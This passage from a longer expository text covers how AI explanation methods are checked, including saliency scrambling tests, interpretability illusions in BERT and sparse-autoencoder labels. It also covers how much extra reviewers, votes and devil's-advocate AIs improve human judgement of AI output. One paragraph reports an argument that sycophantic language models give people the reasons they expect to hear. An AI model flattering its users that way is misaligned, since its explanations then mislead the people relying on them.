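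## How researchers have judged their own explanation methods

Researchers who invent explanation methods can check their own judgement more easily than doctors can, because they can run a method on a network they have deliberately broken and see whether the result still looks convincing. For years, though, they often judged methods by whether the results looked sensible, as Pafla and colleagues admitted doing with their highlights.

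### History: heat-maps of a scrambled network

An image classifier is a stack of layers. The bottom layers respond to simple things such as edges, and the top layers combine these into a label such as "junco", a small bird. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat-map of what the network used should depend on those weights. They tested this in four steps:

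1. Compute the heat-map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer with random numbers and compute the heat-map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

By the end, the network is only guessing, so a map that still looks the same cannot be showing what it had learned.

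When the researchers scrambled the network, plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed a lot. So did maps from GradCAM, which marks the broad regions that the last image-processing layer responded to. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It produces crisp, attractive outlines, but its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

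In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so the network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The researchers argue by comparison that if a heat-map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

With integrated gradients, the method that González and Pafla tested on text, people could still make out the bird after several rounds of scrambling. But each pixel's number also has a sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the label. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Someone looking at a map that shows only the strength of each pixel would miss this drop.

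### Why the pictures looked right

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's value by an average of its gradients. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradients are. The digit therefore stands out even if the gradients are random.

Adebayo and colleagues found another reason outlines can appear. In a tiny network with a single layer of filters, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are switched on. In a patch of plain sky, the same units are on everywhere, so the map is flat. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active units changes and a line appears, even if the filters are random. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

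Most people would also expect a bird classifier to use a bird's outline. To show that matching this expectation proves little, the researchers ran an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained model. Its pictures looked very much like the maps that had failed the test. The researchers warn that anyone who reads such edges as an explanation "is at risk of confirmation bias".

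The warning is reasonable, but nobody had recorded what earlier researchers expected to see. The test shows that looking at the pictures was a poor check, but it doesn't show that people trusted them because of confirmation bias.

### Objections to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test used pictures that were too easy. If a photograph contains a single object in the middle, a good map for the trained network will highlight that object. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the object, so a good map for that network would look much the same, and the similarity would not be evidence of a flaw in the method.

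Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps from a trained and an untrained network ought to differ. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso when it was trained. An edge detector would have outlined both in each case, so Guided Backpropagation must depend on the model to some extent. The evidence consists of example pictures rather than scores, but Yona and Greenfeld knew in advance which photograph should be highlighted.

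*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the scrambling test with one that blurs patches of the picture and checks whether the output changes most when the blurred patches are the brightest ones on the map. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the scrambling test but clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the blurring test.

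Some researchers think the scrambling test favours noisy maps. The maps that change most after scrambling get the best scores, and two maps of random specks don't resemble each other. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may be partly why they passed.

Scrambling a network from the top down also leaves its lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, whatever their weights, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. This objection no longer applies once the whole network is random, and the Guided Backpropagation maps did not change even then. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still holds for a fully random network, at least with pictures of a single object. Failing the scrambling test is therefore a good reason to suspect a method only if the trained and untrained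 networks should have been using different parts of the picture.

### History: data scientists and rearranged charts

People who use explanation tools at work do not seem much harder to convince. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 employees of a large technology company US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts of a simpler kind of model, which adds up a separate effect for each input.

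The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For instance, they changed the recorded age of one in ten high earners to 38, which put a spike in the age chart. Only four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

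Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Rearranging the names made no detectable difference to how reasonable people found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model on the "ready" side of the scale. One participant who had seen rearranged charts wrote an account of why those inputs would point to a high income, and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

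People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the nonsense did affect their judgement. But few of them said that anything was wrong.

Coming up with a story to fit the chart resembles confirmation bias, but many of these people may not have understood the charts. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately describe what its scores measured, and someone who doesn't know what a bar means can hardly tell that it is in the wrong place. Others trusted the tools because they were popular. One person in the smaller study said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

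Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and had less confidence in the model. The correlation between experience and confidence was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence.

### History: a unit with three meanings

Researchers also try to explain the units inside a network. The usual method is to feed in thousands of sentences, pick out the ten that activate a unit most, and see what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with BERT, an early language model from Google.

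Unit 221 seemed to represent the meaning of songs when it was tested on questions from Quora. On Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. On novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the unit and probably stopped looking.

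To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets were the top ten for a single unit, some were the top ten for a random mixture of units, and some were ten random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| Ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a single unit | 80% | 8% | 12% |
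| Top ten for a random mixture of units | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

When each person's judgement is counted separately, annotators saw a pattern in a third of the random sets. One annotator recorded almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

The illusion was only partly imagined, because the top-ten sets usually did have something in common. The mistake was to conclude that a unit stood for the same thing in every dataset. Units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the study's four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, so they form clusters, and that each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to come from the same cluster and resemble one another, which is why a random mixture of units looked as meaningful as a real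 unit. Many units did track some of the same words in all four datasets, including common ones such as "can" and "she".

Researchers have since disagreed about what counts as an "illusion". Makelov and colleagues (2023) applied the word to methods that find a concept in a network by altering part of the network's activity. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions under that definition. Researchers therefore need to check tests for illusions too, by applying them to explanations they have good reason to accept.

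### Dead salmon in language models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found what looked like brain activity tracking the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon brain-scan experiment with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations.

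A second result in the paper, which is harder to dismiss, came from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activity. The probe could predict the sentiment of the sentences with some accuracy, although the network was random and had never been trained. Presumably, the network still passed on enough information about the words for the probe to learn from. A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network computed it or uses it.

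The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the real network's result beats those from all 20 random copies, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Many of these checks take little computation because researchers do not have to retrain the network.

### Labels for internal features

Much recent work on language models uses sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. There can be millions of features, so another language model usually labels them by reading the passages that activate each feature most and describing what they share. Each label is then scored by how well a language model can use it to predict which other text will activate the feature.

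In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used automated metrics to score labels for trained language models and for copies with random weights. In the larger models, the labels scored about equally well in both. The scores still carried some information, because they fell to near chance in another control, in which the researchers gave every word a new random representation each time it appeared.

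The labels for the random networks may well have been accurate, since those networks' features tended to respond to one word or a few, which made them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in the later layers were less tied to particular words, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Even when a language model does all the labelling and scoring, people can still mistake an accurate label for evidence of something the network learned.

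A label can also fail when someone uses it to write new passages that should activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested this and found features with label scores above 0.9 that never responded to the new passages. In three of its eight examples, this may be because the passages began with the triggering text. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) adds that one label can correctly describe many features, in which case it does not identify any of them.

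*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. When the researchers used five features at a time to detect a concept, the partly random versions did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones.

Human experts also find it hard to judge these labels. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts diagnosed what had gone wrong with the labels of ambiguous features, and their diagnoses scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pooling their work helped mainly by replacing more of the automatic diagnoses with human ones, which produced a net gain of 158 correct answers. Majority voting gained only nine, but it could do little because only 33 features had diagnoses from more than one expert.

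### Explanations graded by resemblance

When a language model explains its own answer, researchers usually measure the explanation's plausibility by asking people to rate it or by comparing it with one written by a person. In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues object that this comparison treats one person's reasons as the standard. Suppose two people call a comment hate speech, one because of a slur and the other because of a threat. If the reference explanation mentions the slur, a model that mentions the threat scores lower, even though its reason is also good.

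They also point out that sycophancy makes models more likely to give people the reasons they expect. High plausibility scores may therefore reflect both the models' sycophancy and the way researchers score explanations. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, so it doesn't show how large either effect is.

Matching people's expectations is a reasonable measure of plausibility, but it misleads when someone reads the score as evidence of how the model decided. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest allowing several valid reference explanations and taking the raters' expertise into account. That would be fairer to unusual reasons, but it would still reward a model for saying what some person would have said. They also want researchers to test whether explanations help people spot errors and decide when to ask for human review. They accept that these tests do not remove the need for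 faithfulness, because people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

The bank could run a control here too, by asking its model to write a letter approving the same self-employed applicant. If loan officers find the approval letter as convincing as the refusal, their ratings are weak evidence of why the model refused. Palta and colleagues came close to this design by having GPT-4o argue both for and against every answer.

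### What a control cannot prove

Each of these checks uses a control case in which a convincing explanation should not appear, and tests whether one does. The checks work best if the reviewers do not know which case is the control, as in the BERT study. The correct explanation must also be different in the control, and Yona and Greenfeld found that pictures of a single object do not meet this condition.

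*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a check "a low bar". A faulty charting tool could calculate the right number for each item on the loan form but print it next to the wrong item, so that the −24 for existing debts appears beside the eight years in the same trade. The whole chart would still change if the bank scrambled its system, so the tool would pass the check despite being wrong about every applicant.

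Sometimes there may be no single right explanation. Suppose the bank's system refuses anyone with high debts and also refuses anyone with two missed payments, and the applicant has both. Deleting only one of these from the form would not change the decision. One chart could attribute the refusal to the debts and another to the missed payments, and both would fit equally well. Both could also pass the scrambling test, since scrambling would destroy both rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, or find a test that separates them. In this case, the decision would change only if the bank deleted both the debts and the missed payments.

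## What adding reviewers can and cannot correct: the arithmetic

A control case can expose a faulty explanation method, but organisations usually check one person's judgement by asking more people. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose several loan officers have read the same 100 explanations over a month, and each estimates how many were faulty. The bank later tests the system and finds that 50 were faulty. Officers at this bank overestimate by 10 on average, which is their shared bias. Individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20.

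Statisticians usually square errors, so that large ones count for more and overestimates don't offset underestimates. For one officer, the expected squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. For the average of *n* officers, the calculation has three steps:

1. The average is wrong by the shared bias *b* plus the average of the officers' individual errors.
2. Over many such exercises, the individual errors average zero, so the expected squared error is *b*² plus the variance of their average.
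3. Squaring that average means multiplying every officer's error by itself and by everyone else's, then dividing the total by *n*². The *n* products of an error with itself average *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation. The other *n*(*n* − 1) products average *r* × *s*², where *r* is the correlation between two officers' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical).

Adding these up gives:

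expected squared error = *b*² + *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

| Correlation between errors | One officer | Five officers | 100 officers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 180 | 104 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 260 | 203 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 468 | 460 | 460 |

If the officers' errors are unrelated, five officers remove most of the noise, but no number of officers can bring the mean squared error below 100, the square of their shared bias. Correlated errors raise that limit. A shared bias pushes the estimates the same way every month, while a correlated error might push them all up one month and down the next, perhaps because one month's letters were unusually convincing.

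Officers who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and a hot or noisy room as possible causes.

In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) treats a group of *n* judges with correlation *r* as equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent judges. Twelve judges whose personal biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove those biases only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. Their moment-to-moment inconsistency still averages out, so the panel's verdicts are steadier than one member's but almost as biased.

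The bank cannot detect this from the estimates alone. The expected variance among the officers' estimates is *s*² × (1 − *r*), which is 400 if their errors are unrelated and 40 if the correlation is 0.9. The shared bias does not affect this variance. Officers who agree closely could therefore all be accurate or all be making the same mistake.

### Officers who lean in opposite directions

Now suppose that two officers distrust the system and overestimate the number of faulty explanations by 10 on average, while two enthusiasts underestimate it by 10. Each reviewer's estimates still have a standard deviation of 20, and their random errors are unrelated. The opposite biases cancel in the group's average, which has an expected squared error of 400 ÷ 4 = 100. If all four reviewers distrusted the system, the expected squared error would be 200. The mixed group halves it even though its members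 are no more accurate individually, which is the basic argument for using diverse reviewers.

The leanings cancel out only if they are similar in size. If the enthusiasts underestimated by 30, the group would underestimate by 10 on average, and its expected error would again be 200.

The officers also have to respond to the evidence. If two of them always answer 80 and the other two always answer 20, the average is 50 whether the right number is 50 or 5. The average then shows only what the officers believed beforehand, as it did for the users of the sycophantic chatbot.

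### Majority votes

Many reviews end in a yes-or-no decision. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Suppose three officers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always err together instead, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If their errors are independent but a persuasive wrong explanation leaves each officer with a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. With five officers this falls to 31.7%, because adding officers makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each officer is more likely to choose.

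An overall accuracy of 70% can hide such cases. Suppose officers are right 80% of the time on three quarters of applications and 40% of the time on the rest, where the explanation is misleading. Three officers reach 76.0% and eleven reach 80.3%. Adding more officers after that lowers accuracy towards 75%, because a huge group would get every ordinary case right and every misleading one wrong.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved a similar limit for juries. If all the jurors see the same evidence, the majority's accuracy can only approach the probability that the evidence is not misleading. When ten jurors have acquitted a guilty defendant, the eleventh will probably do the same, because the evidence must have been misleading. Dietrich and List call evidence misleading only if it would fool an ideal judge, and loan officers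 may be easier to fool than that.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far real groups fall short of independence in *Tool and Trainer?*. In one experiment, 336 medical trainees in China judged whether growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous. Some had help from an AI system during training, some during the task, some during both and some not at all. The researchers then combined the answers of every possible group of three within each condition.

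| AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the task | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, combining three trainees' judgements raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, about a third of the gain expected if their errors were independent. Their errors could overlap even without a shared opinion, because some scans are hard for everyone. Training with AI made individual trainees more accurate, but the gain from combining their judgements fell slightly further short of the gain expected from independent errors.

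Surprisingly, the shortfall was smallest when everyone had help from the same AI system during the task. The system was right on 25 of the 30 scans, so it may have helped people with scans that most of them would otherwise have misread. Trainees also rejected its wrong answers about two thirds of the time. A less accurate or more persuasive system could increase the shortfall.

Accuracy below one half also occurs in practice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets to test a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, was right 47% of the time. The cases that misled the AI seem to have misled people too. The procedure still beat giving people AI advice, because the AI was right in 77% of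 cases and the second person usually agreed with it when it was right.

A unanimous vote should also reassure the bank less when the officers' errors are correlated. If the three officers, who are each right 70% of the time, err independently, a unanimous verdict is right 92.7% of the time. If they always err together, every verdict is unanimous but only 70% are right.

A review can succeed and still produce a split vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will almost always have a correct majority, but at least two will dissent about 61% of the time.

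### Why diversity has a price

A simple identity links the error of a group's average to the differences among its members:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof. Each person's error is the group's error plus that person's difference from the group average. Squaring this and averaging over everyone shows that the average individual squared error is the sum of the group's squared error, the variance and a leftover term. The leftover term is zero because differences from an average add up to zero.

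The variance is never negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average member's. *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* argues that this identity cannot show by itself that diversity helps, because it always holds. A more varied group may also have a larger average individual error, so more varied reviewers are not always better.

Suppose one officer estimates that 55 of the 100 explanations were faulty and another estimates 65, when the right number is 50. The bank adds a third officer, who answers either 30 or 90.

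| Estimates | Group average | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 65 | 60 | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| 55, 65, 30 | 50 | 217 | 217 | 0 |
| 55, 65, 90 | 70 | 617 | 217 | 400 |

In both cases the third officer is the least accurate of the three and raises the variance by the same amount. The answer of 30 removes the group's error because it is wrong in the opposite direction to the others, while the answer of 90 quadruples the error.

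In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) advise against simply maximising diversity, because it reduces error only if the ensemble members' own bias and variance stay the same. In one of their tests, small neural networks disagreed with each other more than larger ones did, but the larger ones did better as a group because each was more accurate.

The identity also does not apply to majority votes. When three officers split two to one, the vote corrects the third officer if the other two are right but overrules a correct officer if they are wrong, although the amount of disagreement is the same. Adding weaker voters can therefore make a decision less accurate. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two independent colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, and all votes count equally, the majority is right only 79.2% of the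 time.

A reviewer who judges differently from the others can improve a group more than a more accurate reviewer would. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 questions about world events to look for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five AI models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its predictions were less correlated with those of the other leading models. Leaving it out lowered the group's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers give no margins of error and chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

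### Which differences matter

Differences between reviewers are useful when they make the reviewers wrong on different cases or in different directions. These differences can come from prior beliefs, as with the officers who distrusted the system and those who liked it, or from information or methods. Five officers who each read a different 100 explanations have seen 500 between them, so an unusual batch affects only one officer's estimate. If one officer reads the letters while another deletes inputs to see whether the decision changes, a persuasive but false letter may fool only the first.

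*Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which groups that mixed intuitive and analytical judgements did better than groups that used only one kind. This was true in the third experiment even though individual analytical judgements were more accurate than intuitive ones.

Age, gender and nationality are only proxies for such differences. According to *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, a small, socially diverse group can do better than a homogeneous one only if social identity predicts people's judgements at least moderately well. The leanings also have to offset each other. Two officers of different ages who trained at the same bank and read the same letters may make more similar errors than two of the same age who trained differently.

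### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Confirmation bias is the error most likely to cancel out across reviewers, because reviewers with opposed beliefs should misread the evidence in opposite directions. This assumes that they record their judgements before discussing them, since discussion can make their errors more alike.

Belief bias can also cancel out across reviewers, but the result may be less useful. If officers rate a refusal letter by whether they agree with the refusal, a panel evenly split on the decision will give it a middling score. That score mainly reflects how many of them would have refused the loan.

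Recency bias is harder to remove. If the last explanation was absurd and everyone who saw it raises their estimate of faulty ones by 10, they share that bias, and adding officers who saw the same ending will not reduce it. Varying the order would help only partly. In the robot experiment, only the people who saw the failures last rated the robot much lower at the end, so averaging their ratings with those of an equal number who saw the failures first would roughly halve the error. Everyone would still have seen the same worst moment, so any effect of the peak would remain.

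Memory errors cancel out in an average when people forget different things, but not when they tend to misremember in the same direction. The 20% time saving that developers reported in METR's trial was already a group average, yet the logs showed a slowdown.

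## Experiments in which reviewers confer or hear opposing arguments

The calculations for averages and votes assume that each reviewer's judgement is fixed, but judgements change when reviewers talk. One loan officer may notice that a refusal letter misstates the application and convince the others. A confident officer can also talk the others out of a correct view.

Most experiments on discussion measure whether people accept an AI system's answer, and only some of the systems gave reasons. These experiments are therefore better evidence about overreliance than about how people judge explanations.

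### Groups of four solving logic puzzles

Discussion and AI advice both seem to have helped the 46 master's students in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026). The students worked on 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot that gave an answer and a reason for each. The researchers scripted the chatbot to be right about the first nine puzzles and wrong about six of the last ten, so its overall accuracy was 68%.

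Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Twenty-two students then saw the chatbot's answer and made a final choice by themselves. The others worked in groups of four. Some groups discussed the puzzle for a minute, saw the chatbot's answer and took another minute to decide. The other groups saw the chatbot's answer and then had two minutes to talk. The first column of the table combines the group members' own answers, giving more weight to confident ones.

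| | Members' own answers | After discussion alone | Final answer with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that talked first | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| Groups that saw the chatbot first | 58% | – | 79% |

Students who worked alone with the chatbot got 69% of their final answers right, about the same as the chatbot itself. The groups did better, but the difference is less than two standard errors even if every answer is treated as independent. The sample is also tiny. Natali and colleagues report six groups, although their error counts fit seven.

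Natali and colleagues' figures suggest that the chatbot reduced errors more than talking with peers did, although they conclude that talking with peers is still the most powerful way to improve human performance. In the groups that talked first, discussion alone removed 6 of 38 errors, and the step that added the chatbot removed 13 of the remaining 32. The students were still talking during that second step, so the chatbot may not account for all of the second reduction, but it probably accounts for most of it.

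Groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the chatbot. This result is based on at most 42 group decisions, since there were about seven groups and six wrong answers. Participants rated their confidence only before the discussion, so the experiment didn't measure whether talking made them more confident.

### Pairs and trios predicting reoffending

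A larger experiment found the opposite effect on overreliance. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 crowd workers predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three people worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, who talked in an online chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

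Every participant saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to assess defendants. The task was hard for both people and the AI. COMPAS was right in 56.7% of the cases in the experiment, and people without its help in a pilot study were right 47.5% of the time.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
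| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Groups followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the extra errors when it was wrong largely offset the gains when it was right.

Majority voting would produce some of this without any social pressure. If three people vote independently and each follows a wrong prediction 53% of the time, the majority follows it about 54% of the time. If each follows a right prediction 63% of the time, the majority follows it 69% of the time. The groups followed wrong predictions 68% of the time and right ones 76% of the time, so something in the discussion seems to have pushed them towards the AI.

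A possible explanation is in the chat logs, where many groups opened with the AI's prediction and some used it to settle disagreements. In one group, two members leaned different ways and a third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The rule that everyone had to agree probably encouraged this, because groups couldn't report a split and so had more need for a tiebreaker.

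Discussion did not make people significantly more confident overall, but it did when they correctly rejected a wrong prediction. In those cases, group members' confidence averaged 4.09 out of 5 and individuals' averaged 3.81. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups follow the AI when everyone's opinion is weak and overrule it when one member objects strongly.

Discussion may also have reduced a racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points. The other measures of fairness showed no significant difference between groups and individuals.

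Either of two differences could explain why groups resisted wrong advice in the puzzle experiment but accepted more of it here. The students had each written down an answer before they saw the chatbot's, which may have made them more stubborn, whereas the crowd workers saw the AI's prediction straight away. The puzzles also had answers that one member could demonstrate to the rest, but nobody can demonstrate whether a future crime will happen. The small number of student groups could also explain the results.

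### History: two-person crews

In an aviation study, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks that an automated system helped them monitor. They counted omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not point it out, and commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the system even though other instruments contradict it.

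Crews made commission errors (following a wrong automated instruction) and omission errors (missing a problem because no alarm sounded) as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because trained people can question an instruction they see but have nothing to question when an alarm is missing. Professional pilots also make both errors.

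A bank that assigns two officers to each case should therefore not assume that the second will notice what the explanation leaves out. When an applicant's religion swayed a language model's decision but was missing from its stated reasons, a second reader would have found no mention of it either.

### A second opinion without a conversation

Showing people someone else's answer is easier than having them confer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had 428 crowd workers judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI system gave them its answer for every review and got 15 right. Some participants also saw the answers of a "peer", another worker who had judged the reviews without the AI.

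Peers' opinions reduced overreliance, but they also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, and the table converts part of it into the chance that a typical participant would follow the AI on a typical review. The table covers only peers who usually agreed with the AI.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
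|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Peer agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Peer disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A dissenting peer lowered the chance that reviewers followed the AI by 20 percentage points when it was right and 24 when it was wrong. On these figures, showing dissent improves accuracy only if at least 45% of the dissenting opinions come when the AI is wrong. This AI was wrong only 25% of the time, so a peer would have to be fairly good at spotting its errors for the disagreement to be worth showing.

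Lu and colleagues chose one set of peers because they disagreed with the AI on 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong about only five reviews, so these peers must have been wrong about at least nine. This set reduced overreliance the most, but mainly by making people distrust the AI in general.

Participants who saw these peers' opinions were also more confident in their correct decisions than people who saw no second opinion. Confidence in wrong decisions did not differ reliably between any two groups.

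In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI system. The label made little difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four versions with second opinions and did not improve in the others.

A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once, and whose peers usually agreed with the AI, relied less on its wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. This is promising, but people who chose to ask may differ from those who didn't. Across all participants, the option had the same mixed effect as before.

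### A language model as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured view, gives people reasons to consider, which a peer's bare answer does not. Research on human groups has found that the role can improve decisions, but that dissent works best when the dissenter believes it and that playing the part can be uncomfortable. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now a very old model, as the devil's advocate.

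The 350 participants formed 120 groups and again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. This time everyone made a prediction alone before seeing the AI's, then discussed the case and could change their answer, and the majority decided the group's prediction. The researchers had trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. It predicted correctly for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall.

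The experiment tested four versions of the devil's advocate. Each challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and either posted three objections at the start or joined the discussion throughout. A fifth set of groups talked without a devil's advocate.

Only the version that kept challenging the AI significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about seven percentage points. With four versions to compare and a p-value of 0.047, this could easily be a chance result. The gain came mainly from the kinds of defendant the AI had trained on, rather than those it was worst at judging. No version significantly reduced overreliance.

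This pattern is less surprising given that the devil's advocate received the defendant's profile and the AI's prediction, but no information about how the researchers had trained the AI. It argued as hard against correct predictions as against incorrect ones, so its objections were not evidence of an error. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving it details of the training data, which would let it object where the AI is weakest.

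People who used the version with the highest measured accuracy rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in the groups where the devil's advocate challenged the AI only at the start. They also rated their teammates' usefulness at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. An organisation that chose its review procedure by asking staff how well it went would probably reject the most accurate one.

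Challenging the majority had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it might help in other ways. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior group member found a language-model devil's advocate reassuring because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Junior members described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought it was not worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies groups with unequal power, using a language model that either offers counterarguments or mediates.

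### Two opposed advisers or one

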